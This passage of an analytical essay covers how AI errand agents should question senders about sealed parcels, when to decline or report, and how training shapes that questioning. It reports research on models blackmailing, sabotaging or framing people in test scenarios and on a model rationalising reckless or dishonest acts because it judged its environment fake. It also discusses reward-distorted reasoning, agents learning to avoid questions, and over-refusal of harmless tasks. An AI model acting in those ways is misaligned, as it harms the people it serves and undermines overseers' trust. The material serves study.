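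Memory makes it harder for an agent to be discreet. In *HEAMS* (2026), a comparison of memory systems for agents, an agent without memory leaked in 2.9% of scenarios but was helpful in only a third of the tasks. An agent that could see everything leaked in 69.0% of scenarios. Letting the agent recall only what a task required brought leaks down to 31.8% and kept it helpful in 70.1% of tasks. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small model's leaks built up to about 26% after 48 tasks, and that a training method kept them below 5%.

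These experiments mostly concern messages, forms and shopping sites, not what an agent tells a courier about a parcel. Still, an agent that includes private items in a list of office supplies for a colleague could easily write too much in the "contents" field of a courier's form.

### From a yes-or-no question to a knife

The ways of finding out about a sealed box can be ranked by how much they expose. This order is a judgment, with the least intrusive first:

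1. Ask for a yes-or-no assurance. If the sender says that nothing on a short list is in the box, the courier learns almost nothing else about it.
2. Ask for a category, such as "documents" or "a small medical item". The narrower the categories, the more the answer gives away.
3. Get someone else to vouch for the contents. A pharmacy can confirm that a parcel is safe to carry without naming the drug, though its own name is a clue.
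4. Scan the box. The operator sees shapes, including those of things that have nothing to do with safety.
5. Open it.

Vouching could also go first on the list. A pharmacist who packed the parcel already knows what is in it, so the courier learns only that it is safe, and nobody else learns anything new. If the sender has to show a stranger what is in her box to get that confirmation, vouching is closer to opening it.

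Who learns what a package contains can matter more than how they learn it. A customs officer 500 miles away who opens a box of HIV medication may do less harm than a neighbor who hears the words "a small medical item". If an agent hires a worker who lives near the sender, it should probably keep even the category of the cargo vague, as long as the worker still gets any safety information.

The ranking also has little to do with how well each method works against liars, since only the last three can catch one.

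### Records and robot cameras

Asking a sender what is in her parcel can expose her long after the delivery. If she tells an agent that the box contains HIV medication, the deployer's files then contain that information. The police generally need a warrant to open the sealed box, but they can often get a company's records with a subpoena, which requires less evidence. An agent that asks about the contents, even without opening the box, could therefore leave her with less legal protection than if it had asked nothing.

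Robots collect such records even without asking questions. In February 2023, two men tried to steal a Serve Robotics delivery robot in Hollywood. 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD* cites emails, obtained through a records request, showing that a Serve employee sent the police the robot's video in March. The company uploaded footage again in July in response to a subpoena. Both men were convicted.

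Companies commonly report crimes against their own property, and the Los Angeles police said that they receive robot footage only when the delivery company is the victim, according to Westside Today's *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted “Bot-Napping”* (2023). But Serve's privacy policy let the company share information whenever it thought this necessary to protect the rights, property or safety of Serve, people who interact with it, or the public. Serve said that it routinely deleted its camera feeds but, as 404 Media pointed out, didn't say how long it kept them. The emails also show the company and the police seeking a closer relationship. A detective on the case later told 404 Media that more crimes are solved "when there is a partnership".

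That footage was of a street, and the bystanders had never agreed to any policy. A camera inside the compartment would help an operator confirm that its robot left empty, but it would also film people's groceries and prescriptions. If the company kept the video, the police could ask for that too.

For most deliveries, a deployer could record that the agent asked about dangerous goods and got a satisfactory answer, without keeping the answer itself. It has to keep some details longer, because an auditor can't check an agent's questions without a record of them. The deployer should set and publish these retention periods in advance, because deleting evidence after a subpoena arrives could itself be a crime.

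## How much to ask, and whether to proceed, decline or report

Each question about a parcel takes some of the sender's time and may create a record of personal information about her. An agent must therefore decide when a question is worth asking and what to do if the answer is unsatisfactory.

### A rule for asking

One simple rule is to ask when

p × H × d > c

where

- p is the chance that the errand is harmful, given what the agent knows so far
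- H is the harm it would do
- d is the chance that asking prevents the harm
- c is the cost of asking, in time, privacy and lawful errands wrongly refused.

The left side is the harm that the question prevents on average. Everything has to be in the same unit, such as dollars, which is a crude way to measure something like privacy.

Nobody appears to have proposed this rule for errand agents, but it resembles a well-known rule in negligence law. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless to skip a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident times the damage. The rule for asking adds d because a question can easily fail, as when a drug dealer answers "books" and the agent carries the drugs anyway.

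The rule applies to each question separately. In the earlier example of the loose batteries, 2 percent of boxes held one, and three-quarters of their senders mentioned it when asked. Suppose each battery does $20 of damage on average. Asking "Is there a battery in it?" prevents about 30 cents of damage per box. If the question takes ten seconds and causes the sender trouble worth 10 cents, the agent should ask everyone. These numbers are invented. "What is in the box?" is a greater burden because the answer can be private, so the agent needs a better reason to ask it.

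### A million errands

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 errands and 100 of them are illicit. An automatic check flags 90 percent of the illicit ones and 1 percent of the lawful ones. These numbers are invented too, and most real checks would probably be less accurate.

The check produces 90 correct flags and 9,999 false alarms. It catches nearly all of the illicit errands, but fewer than 1 in 100 of the errands it flags are illicit, because lawful errands are so much more common.

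Suppose the agent then asks about each flagged errand, and the answers clear 95 percent of the lawful errands and 30 percent of the illicit ones, because their senders have a good story ready. That leaves 63 illicit errands and about 500 lawful ones. The share of illicit errands has risen to 11 percent, so eight out of nine people who failed both the check and the question have done nothing wrong.

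If H is $50,000, c is $5 and the agent stops every errand that the question doesn't clear, then d is 0.7 and asking is worth more than it costs only when p is above 1 in 7,000. On an errand that no check has examined, p is 1 in 10,000, so asking is worth about $3.50, less than its $5 cost. Asking is worth about $312 on a flagged errand and about 35 cents on one that the check has passed.

| Policy | Questions asked | Cost of asking | Illicit errands stopped | Harm prevented | Lawful errands refused |
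|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone | 1,000,000 | $5 million | 70 | $3.5 million | about 50,000 |
| Ask only after a flag | 10,089 | about $50,000 | 63 | $3.15 million | about 500 |

Asking everyone stops seven more illicit errands, at the price of nearly a million more questions and 49,500 more refusals.

Asking a question after a flag would be worthwhile even if the check were much less accurate. If it flagged 3 percent of lawful errands instead of 1 percent, only about 0.3 percent of its flags would be right, but a question would still be worth about $105. Flags this unreliable can justify a polite question but not an accusation.

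### What the rule leaves out

The 1 percent of lawful errands that the check flags may not be spread evenly. Suppose 100,000 of the lawful errands come from one poor neighborhood, where the check flags 5 percent of them, and it flags about 0.56 percent everywhere else. The total is still 9,999 false alarms. But someone in that neighborhood who sends a parcel every week has to explain herself two or three times a year, while someone elsewhere who does the same has to about once in three and a half years. The rule doesn't distinguish this from an even spread because it uses only totals. A deployer would have to compare false alarm rates between groups as a separate step, and might reasonably accept a less accurate check that treats people more equally.

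The customer has to answer the question, but it is the retiree who loses the savings. A deployer that counts only its own losses will therefore set H far too low and ask too rarely.

Criminals will also learn what questions the agents ask. If one question stops 70 percent of illicit errands in the first month, many of their senders will have a better answer by the third month. The deployer would have to keep measuring d, which is difficult because it seldom finds out which cleared errands were illicit.

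Finally, some checks are mandatory. For example, an agent buying whiskey must always check the customer's age. If an agent already has information that makes a crime highly probable, it shouldn't proceed just because the harm would be small.

### How lawyers decide how much to ask

Lawyers have a similar problem, since a client may want a company set up or money moved for reasons the lawyer can't see. In August 2023 the American Bar Association changed its model rules of conduct, partly because of concerns about money laundering. The rules now require a lawyer to "inquire into and assess the facts and circumstances of each representation" before accepting it, and to keep doing so as the work goes on. They bind lawyers only in states that adopt them.

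The ABA's ethics committee explained the change in Formal Opinion 513 (2024). Every new matter needs some inquiry, but the amount depends on the risk that the client will use the lawyer's services for a crime or fraud. The factors include who the client is, how well the lawyer knows them, what work they want, which countries are involved, and who is paying into or receiving money from the lawyer's accounts. A lawyer may need to make almost no inquiry when a longtime client wants a simple will, but should ask many questions when a stranger wants to move money through several foreign companies.

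A lawyer may take the work if a reasonable inquiry suggests that crime or fraud is unlikely, and must refuse if they know the client wants help with a crime. In the difficult cases between these, the lawyer may need to ask more. Under an earlier ABA opinion, from 2020, the lawyer must decline when the facts already suggest a high probability of crime and the client refuses to explain.

This differs slightly from the six-step guidance for exporters, under which a seller who sees no red flags has no general duty to check. The lawyers' version seems the better model for an agent, because "some inquiry" can mean reading the order and the messages it already has, without asking the customer anything.

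But a client's answers to a lawyer are usually confidential, and courts generally can't force the lawyer to reveal them unless the client was using the lawyer to commit a crime. A customer's answers to a delivery app don't have this protection, so the customer gives up more privacy by answering, and the agent should ask for less than a lawyer would.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

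Two large developers have published long descriptions of how their models should behave. Neither was written for couriers, but both cover the main choices.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, suggests a thought experiment for deciding when to give the benefit of the doubt. Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, so it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help, while others are fine even if most senders mean badly, because little harm could result. This is close to p × H, with the sealed-box errand as the message and the million customers as the senders.

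In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to assume positive intent and avoid trivial clarifying questions. But when an agent is unsure what the user wants, it should lean toward caution and limit damage it couldn't undo. For example, cash is hard to recover once the agent hands it over, but a box moved to the wrong apartment can usually be moved back.

OpenAI has revised the document since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports a new example that is useful for errands. An agent pays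 a user's bills automatically but asks first if a payee's bank details have changed. The question protects the user, so the agent can ask it without suspecting the user of anything.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That seems a fair criticism of the bank details example, since almost anyone would ask. An example about a principal who politely declines to describe a box would have been more instructive.

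Anthropic and OpenAI both let unverified claims count as evidence. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can give more latitude to someone who seems to be a doctor asking about drug doses, while remembering that people pretend to be doctors. Other people's text gets less weight as an instruction. In the 2025 Spec, web pages, tool results and quoted text had no authority of their own. If a hired worker sends a photo of a note taped to the box that reads "new address, leave it behind the garage", the agent should treat the note as information about the box and ask the principal about it. Under the 2026 Spec, models should also separate what the user said from what they inferred, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). An agent that guesses "books" and writes it on a courier's form as the sender's description would break that rule.

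When Claude declines, Anthropic wants it to do so openly. It needn't always give its reasons, but it shouldn't deliberately do a poor job and pretend it tried. In its 2025 text, OpenAI similarly asked the model to be explicit when it can't carry out an instruction. Mowshowitz notes a new provision against getting around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. Under this provision, an agent barred from sending a can of gasoline by drone shouldn't quietly pay a stranger to carry it on a bus, where it is also banned.

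The two companies also agree, for now, that a model shouldn't contact outsiders about its user's wrongdoing on its own initiative. Askell and colleagues accept that reporting severe misconduct could in principle be right once other options have run out. But they don't think Claude's judgment is good enough yet, and they note that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. They ask Claude to basically rule out such reporting unless someone with the authority has approved a channel for it. OpenAI's 2025 Spec barred models from acting as enforcers of law or morality. The 2026 version adds that a model should raise concerns about dangerous behavior by AI systems, or about a decision by those in charge, through legitimate channels where these exist. OpenAI itself monitors use automatically and may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm after a person has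 reviewed the case.

In 2026, the Spec's rule on side effects changed from one that no user could override to a default. Side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow now need the user's explicit and specific permission, as 日本時事新聞 explains. This fits cargo poorly, because the person giving permission for a parcel may be the one who wants to harm an outsider. Other parts of the Spec still restrict harmful requests, so the change may make little practical difference, but a deployer shouldn't treat a principal's "yes, I'm sure" as settling whether a risk to someone else is acceptable.

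The models may not follow all of this guidance. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### From going ahead to calling the police

After looking at an errand, an agent can proceed, ask, seek proof, decline, tell the deployer, or tell the authorities. These options run from least to most burdensome for the principal, though the order is a judgment based on the rules above. The agent should normally start near the beginning of the list, but a serious and immediate danger can justify skipping steps.

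Proceeding is right for nearly all errands. The agent doesn't need to note that it considered whether the cargo was drugs and dismissed the idea, since that note could embarrass the customer later.

The agent should put the narrowest useful question to the person who can answer it, before the hired worker sets off. OpenAI's 2025 Spec recommends agreeing at the start of a task on what will make the agent pause, and warns that users who must confirm every trivial action will get into the habit of approving everything. A sender given twelve safety questions is likely to tick every box for the same reason.

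If the customer's answer conflicts with something else, such as the weight, the agent can seek proof by asking for an order record or sending the customer to a staffed counter. In the example with a million errands, 63 illicit and about 500 lawful ones remained after the question. If proof clears 90 percent of those lawful errands and 10 percent of the illicit ones, about 57 illicit and 50 lawful errands are left, so a remaining errand is now more likely than not to be illicit. Proof would probably work less well in practice, because many honest people have no receipts.

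**Decline.** The agent may have to decline before it is sure the cargo is harmful. If a box has an 11 percent chance of causing $50,000 in harm, carrying it does about $5,500 of harm on average, while refusing a lawful customer might cost her $40. If the possible harm were only $100, the average would be $11, and carrying the box would be the better choice.

Stopping a delivery partway is harder than refusing it at the start. OpenAI's 2025 text makes inaction the default when two of its highest rules conflict, but if the parcel is already in a worker's car, inaction leaves the worker stuck with it. The agent should have a plan for this, such as asking the worker to return the parcel to the pick-up address or take it to the deployer's depot. If the parcel may be dangerous, the worker should get away from it and call the emergency services.

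An agent with concerns about an errand should tell the deployer, because a person at the company can compare the errand with complaints and other accounts, or phone the customer. The message should give the facts ("the sender said amplifier, the worker said it weighs almost nothing") without a verdict. Customers should know from the start that the agent can report to the deployer, since they may otherwise reasonably think it works only for them.

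Someone at the deployer should normally decide whether to tell the authorities, unless a life is in danger and the company has set up an emergency route in advance.

### What banks must report and couriers needn't

Banks have the best-known duty to report their own customers. Under American rules, a bank generally must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, or if the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and the bank can find no reasonable explanation for it. The bank usually has 30 days to file. It may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for filing one.

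*Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) is a survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that represents large American banks and wants lighter rules. In 2017, trained staff at these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts from their monitoring systems and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of the reports, though the police can find a report useful in a database search years later without ever contacting the bank.

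Carriers have much narrower duties. An airline that discovers undeclared dangerous goods after accepting them must notify the Federal Aviation Administration as soon as practicable, and carriers must also send the transport department a written report within 30 days. These duties cover what someone has found in a shipment, and no similar general rule requires an ordinary courier to report a customer who seems to be sending drugs or collecting the proceeds of a fraud. Federal law punishes people who conceal a felony, but not those who merely fail to report one. UPS had to report cigarette sellers to New York because it had promised to, while the FedEx employees who found cocaine in a torn box called the DEA without any such agreement.

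This leaves a gap when cash moves by courier. A bank may have to report a retiree's $9,000 wire to a stranger, but if he hands a driver the same amount in an envelope, the driver's company probably has no duty to report it.

### Should an AI report the person it works for?

The best argument for reporting is that it could protect the victim. An agent collecting a retiree's savings may be the only participant besides the swindler with enough information to recognize the fraud, and the cash could be gone by the time a human reads the log. If the agent only declines, the swindler may just use another app. A human courier who realized what was happening and merely drove home would seem callous. Fear of prison also doesn't deter an agent, so the public may want some other assurance that it won't conceal crimes. People already tolerate banks that report their customers.

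Loyalty to the user doesn't fully settle whether an agent should report the user's wrongdoing. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues that the developers and deployers of consumer agents should owe users a legal duty of loyalty, above all in fields such as health and finance. Its main target is companies that steer users toward their own products, and it doesn't discuss what happens when the user is the wrongdoer. However, it would require informed consent for any use of a user's data beyond carrying out the instructions, and that includes a report to the police. Read literally, the proposal would let a swindler veto the report, which presumably isn't the intent. Lawyers also owe their clients a strong duty of loyalty, but the ABA's model rules allow them to reveal confidences to prevent death, serious injury, or some large frauds that use the lawyer's services.

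The first argument against reporting is that it would produce many false alarms. If the agent in the example reported every errand that failed both the check and the question, it would report about 500 lawful errands for every million. A service with a million errands a day would send the police more than 180,000 mistaken reports a year, and some of those would lead officers to visit people who were sending medicine.

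An agent that reports people can also be used to harass them. Someone who wants the police to visit an ex-wife could book a collection from her address and tell the agent a suspicious story. Police can question a person who makes a report, but an agent may have nothing to add beyond its log.

Reporting would change what honest people say too. A woman who knows her assistant might call the police will write "household items" and not mention the old phone with the swollen battery, so d falls even for the questions that work best now. And a government could change what the agent reports as easily as it could change what a scanner looks for.

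OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also argues that if OpenAI trained its models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality for a very large number of people. Similarly, one company's view of which customers should be reported to the police would spread to every app that uses its model.

These objections seem decisive against an agent that calls the police on its own judgment, but they are much weaker against one that alerts a trained person at the deployer. That person can phone the retiree, discard the obvious mistakes and take responsibility for deciding whether to report the rest. The arrangement fails if nobody is on duty, so a deployer that accepts cash collections at ten in the evening should have someone available then.

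### A sealed gift

A man asks the agent to send a wrapped box to his sister's apartment for her birthday. He offers the normal price, and both addresses are homes.

Nothing here makes p higher than for any other errand, so it isn't worth asking what is in the box. The agent should ask whether it contains a battery, an aerosol or anything flammable. If he says it is a toy with a battery, the agent can book a service that accepts one. If the courier's form also wants a description, he can type it himself, so the agent doesn't have to guess or keep a record of the present.

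### A box the principal won't describe

Now the woman with the sealed box answers the question about its contents with "I'd rather not say".

How much this matters depends on who refuses to answer. Suppose 10 percent of honest senders and 40 percent of criminals would refuse. These numbers are again invented, and the second may well be too high, because a criminal can just say "books". Her refusal then makes a crime about four times as likely, but that is still only 4 in 10,000. With the same $50,000 of harm and a d of 0.7, another question is worth about $14. That justifies asking one, though the agent has no good reason to think she is a criminal.

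The next question should be less intrusive than the first. Of the ranked methods, a yes-or-no assurance exposes the least, so the agent can read the sender a short list of dangerous and prohibited things and ask whether any of them is in the box. If she says no, and the price, places and weight are ordinary, the agent should proceed, because the contents might just be private, such as divorce papers.

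If she won't answer even that, the agent should decline, because it can't tell whether the box is safe for the person carrying it. It should tell her so and mention any service that would take the box on her terms. It has no reason to report her.

In the version with $300 and an empty parking lot, the price and the place need an explanation. If she won't give one, the agent should refuse, as a lawyer would have to under the ABA's approach when there are strong signs of a crime and the client won't talk. If the same address has drawn complaints before, the agent should also tell the deployer about the request.

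### Cash from an elderly stranger

A principal asks the agent to hire a driver to collect an envelope from an 82-year-old man and bring it to a supermarket parking lot. The envelope contains $9,000 in cash. The principal has never met the man and calls the money a "refundable security payment".

The FBI warned about this pattern in January 2024. It said scammers were sending couriers to collect cash and gold from victims, many of them older people, and put the losses at more than $55 million between May and December 2023. If even half of such errands are frauds, the man loses $4,500 on average. The driver is also in danger, as the Ohio shooting showed.

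Asking the principal for an explanation is nearly useless, because a swindler will have one. The man may not reveal much more, since swindlers often coach their victims to lie to anyone who asks. A person at the deployer could still learn a lot by asking him how he met the recipient and whether anyone told him to keep the payment secret.

The agent should therefore skip most of the steps. It shouldn't send a driver, and it should call back any driver already on the way. It should tell the principal that it won't arrange the collection, but it needn't explain why, since a detailed explanation would help a swindler word the next request better. It should alert the deployer immediately, with the man's address and the principal's exact words.

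The person on duty should then call the man and, if he seems frightened or confused, ask the local police to check on him. This does little harm to an honest principal, because someone who is really owed $9,000 can ask for a check or a bank transfer.

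## Training an agent to ask when it should

Developers train many agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. If a developer gives an errand agent points for completed deliveries and deducts points for refusals, asking about the cargo will mostly hurt the agent's score, because the question delays the delivery and the answer may be a reason to stop. The agent could learn not to ask, or to ignore the worker's message about the weightless amplifier, even if no one intended it.

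This would be a kind of self-blinding, which the export guidance forbids. It would also be harder to spot than the usual kind, because no manager would have told anyone not to ask.

### Does training teach agents not to notice?

Nobody appears to have tested this kind of training on errands, so the evidence comes from other tasks. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), models had to work out what a speaker was referring to and could ask questions first. In one training run, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 practice episodes. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed more. Its reward was still 0.881, not far below the 0.918 of another training method. Other runs of the same method didn't have this problem.

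Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained one version of a model only on whether it finished its tasks. On coding tasks, its score for following users' preferences about how to interact fell from 69 to 57. Its score for asking questions that were easy to answer hardly changed, so the result is weaker evidence than the drop in the first score suggests.

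A commercial example comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an assessment of incidents in which its models had caused harm during security tests. It had trained two versions of one of those models, Claude Mythos 5. The first practiced on exercises that teach a model to respect limits, including some where the task is impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earns a reward only if it accepts this. The second skipped the exercises and also lost points for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior.

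A delivery company choosing between two errand agents could easily make the same choice for the same reasons. But Anthropic made both changes at once, so nobody can separate the effect of the penalty on questions from that of the other change.

Training can also distort the reasons a model gives. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded a small model for one kind of behavior, such as complying with harmful requests, and then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and more often distorted them in its reasoning to justify the rewarded behavior. In one case, it argued that a racist essay would help combat racism by making people angry. An errand agent with the same habit might reason that the sender probably meant a *small* amplifier and continue without asking.

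Howe and Carroll deliberately chose a reward that conflicted with the principles, which a sensible developer would try to avoid. Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning in 2 to 4 percent of its models' training episodes, and the rate didn't rise as reinforcement learning continued. The danger seems real enough to test for, but there is little basis for predicting how often an errand agent would develop biased reasoning.

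### Teaching the reasons

One remedy is to teach a model written principles, as Anthropic does with its constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this. The tests put a model in a fictional job where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, which only lowered the rate to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples, about 85 million tokens (word fragments), lowered it to about 1%. They got the same result with only 3 million tokens of a different kind of conversation, in which a user has the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The most important step in preparing these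 conversations was having Claude rewrite each reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

For cargo, the training data could be conversations such as one in which a warehouse manager asks whether to forward a box after the sender has changed her story. A good reply would explain which facts matter, who could get hurt and what to ask. The model learns to imitate the good replies and isn't scored on each errand.

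This method can fail without the developer noticing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. A developer that trains an agent on a thousand stories about suspicious parcels and then tests it with similar stories could get an excellent score that is little evidence of how the agent will behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a model may memorize a constitution without acting on it.

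### Reasoning from a policy

Another method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to find the rule that applies and reason from it before acting. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a version in which a stronger model supplies the reasoning. For cargo, it might work like this:

1. The developer writes a cargo policy and collects varied errands, each labeled with the issue it raises, if any.
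2. A strong model works through each errand, citing the part of the policy that applies.
3. The errand agent trains on this reasoning and the resulting decisions.
4. Reinforcement learning then improves the agent further, with another model scoring its answers.

The alternative is to put the whole policy into the prompt for every errand. This is slower, and the model may still miss the relevant rule, but it makes the wording easy to change, which can matter a lot. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), robots' models read their safety rules in the prompt, and automatically revising one set of rules raised the share of desired answers from 68.7% to 80.6%.

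A model trained to look for malicious intent may start to see it in harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) proposes rewarding the reasoning separately from the answer, so that a model can consider a suspicion, see that it was wrong and drop it. An errand agent could then consider whether a parcel contains drugs, notice that the weight and price are normal, and book the courier. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) adds harmless and ambiguous requests to the training and scores the model on whether it completes them. For an errand agent, these would be requests such as delivering a wrapped present or moving a family's belongings to a new house.

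### Practice with hidden facts

Neither method gives the agent practice at discovering something halfway through a job. For this purpose, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a set of 300 coding and database tasks, each with several essential facts removed. For example, the agent might have to count "quick pit stops" without being told what counts as quick. The agent can ask a simulated person, who answers only if the question is about one of the missing facts.

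The score, called Ask-F1, combines precision (P), the share of questions that hit a missing fact, and recall (R), the share of missing facts the agent recovers:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that finds four of five missing facts by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its score, the harmonic mean of the two, is only 14.5%. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model on a version of this score. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the gains carried over between coding and database tasks.

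Working through the task helped a lot. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the description. The sealed box is similar, since the worker tells the agent the most useful fact about it after the errand has begun.

To train an agent to ask about cargo, a developer would need a simulated principal, shipper and worker, a courier's booking form, and facts about the box that are hidden from the agent. The score would also have to change, because Ask-F1 treats all missing facts alike, and overlooking a bomb is far worse than overlooking a bottle of shampoo. Every task in HiL-Bench requires questions, so an agent that practiced only on tasks like these could learn that there is always something to ask, when nearly every errand requires no questions about suspicious cargo.

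Anthropic's exercises with impossible tasks are another form of practice. Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, and a version of Mythos 5 partway through training averaged about 5.2. With more of these exercises, the average fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

The weakness of practice in simulations is that a model may learn that nothing there is real. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behavior because a website or application was fake. It was right that these were fake, but Anthropic suspects that so much simulated practice biases models toward assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. An errand agent with that bias might decide that a frightened retiree at the door is part of a test.

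### Rewarding good questions

Developers can also train an agent to ask better questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards a model for when and what it asks, and reports a success rate 80% higher than the untrained model's. Sun and colleagues took precise requests, had a model make them vague, and gave the precise versions to a simulated user. Their agent earned points for finishing the task and for following the user's preferences. It also gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer, and lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that made the user look something up.

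The agent went from asking questions on 50% of vague coding requests to asking on all of them, and it seldom asked about precise requests. A version without the penalties asked more and more bad questions. Programmers in a 33-person trial thought the trained agent asked roughly the right number of questions in 79% of sessions, though some complained that its questions were generic or too numerous.

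This scheme needs changes before it would suit cargo. If the woman with the sealed box says "I'd rather not say", the agent would probably lose 0.1 for having asked, even though her refusal is informative. The simulated users also had no reason to lie, and the questions were for their own benefit. A question about cargo may be for the benefit of the courier or a retiree, so the training would need some simulated senders who lie, forget or refuse to answer.

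Simulated people are unreliable in other ways. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for users with varied personalities, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task and 9% contradicted the task. If honest senders in the practice errands contradict themselves by accident, an agent may learn to ignore contradictions, which are among its best warning signs.

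### One training case

Take the earlier example of a customer returning a phone that may have a swollen battery. The agent can book a drone or a van, and it can open the customer's return note. In one version of the case the note reads "screen lifting at one edge", which is a possible sign of swelling. In the other it reads "wrong color". The hidden truth is the state of the battery, which the simulated customer will describe honestly if asked. The grades might be as follows (the case and all its numbers are invented):

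| The agent's response | "Screen lifting" | "Wrong color" |
|---|---|---|
| Books the drone without asking | −2 | 1 |
| Asks whether the battery is swollen, then books the drone or the van to suit | 1 | 0.9 |
| Asks who used the phone and where, then books the drone | −2.2 | 0.8 |
| Refuses the return | −0.5 | −1 |

Suppose 5 percent of the notes mention a lifting screen. The scores then rank three agents in the right order. An agent that reads the note and asks only when it should averages 1, one that asks everyone about the battery averages 0.905, and one that never asks averages 0.85.

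If the penalty for the needless battery question rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the score for asking everyone drops to 0.81, which is worse than never asking. An agent that reads the notes still does best, but one that hasn't yet learned to read them would score higher by asking nothing, and its training could get stuck there. A small, reasonable-looking penalty on needless questions can therefore teach self-blinding.

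In some practice cases, the screen should be lifting only because the glue has failed. An agent that books the drone without asking then avoids harm by luck, and Trinh and colleagues object to tests that score a lucky guess as highly as a careful question. The grades in the table therefore depend on the facts the agent could see. The hidden truth keeps the customer's answers consistent and determines whether the agent handled them correctly.

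Grading on visible facts also helps with training on crimes. Crimes are too rare in ordinary errands to give an agent enough practice, so a developer will want to add many more to the practice errands. But an agent that finds drugs in half its practice boxes may come to suspect everyone. Including many lawful errands that look odd should reduce that risk. The deployer would still have to check how suspicious the agent is in real use, for instance by sending it on decoy errands.

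### How current agents behave

No one appears to have trained or tested an agent on asking about cargo. *AM-Bench* (2026) reviews several tests of whether agents ask when a request is unclear or incomplete, and limits its own test to innocent gaps in what the user said. In PersonaCUABench, users often left out requirements when they wanted information. Only two models, GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%), asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of these cases. When users wanted something done, agents asked in 78% of the cases where the user had requested a review first, and in 16% where the user had told them to go ahead. A deployer could probably get more questions by instructing its agent to check, although most of the questions agents asked when a review was requested were only requests for confirmation.

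Agents also tend to ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents missing information at different points in a task. On one set of tasks, learning the goal after a tenth of the work raised the success rate from 0.40 to 0.78, but learning it 70% of the way through made no difference. When agents could ask for themselves, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On an errand, the worker could already be at the apartment door by the halfway point.

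Tests of how agents handle harmful requests mostly measure whether they refuse, not whether they ask questions. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 375 harmful tasks, many disguised as ordinary work, and 60 harmless ones.

| Model | Refused harmful tasks | Refused harmless tasks | Refusals made after starting | Harmful steps carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
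| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 8.3% | 74.8% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74.4% | 0% | 2.9% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.2% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 69% |

Agents refused less often when a harmful purpose was better disguised. Most decided at the start whether to refuse and rarely stopped later, but GPT-5 usually stopped partway, as an errand agent would have to after the message about the amplifier. The version of Qwen3 that reasons at length did much worse than the one that doesn't, so reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem. These models are about a year old or more, and some apparent refusals on the longer tasks were probably failures to complete them.

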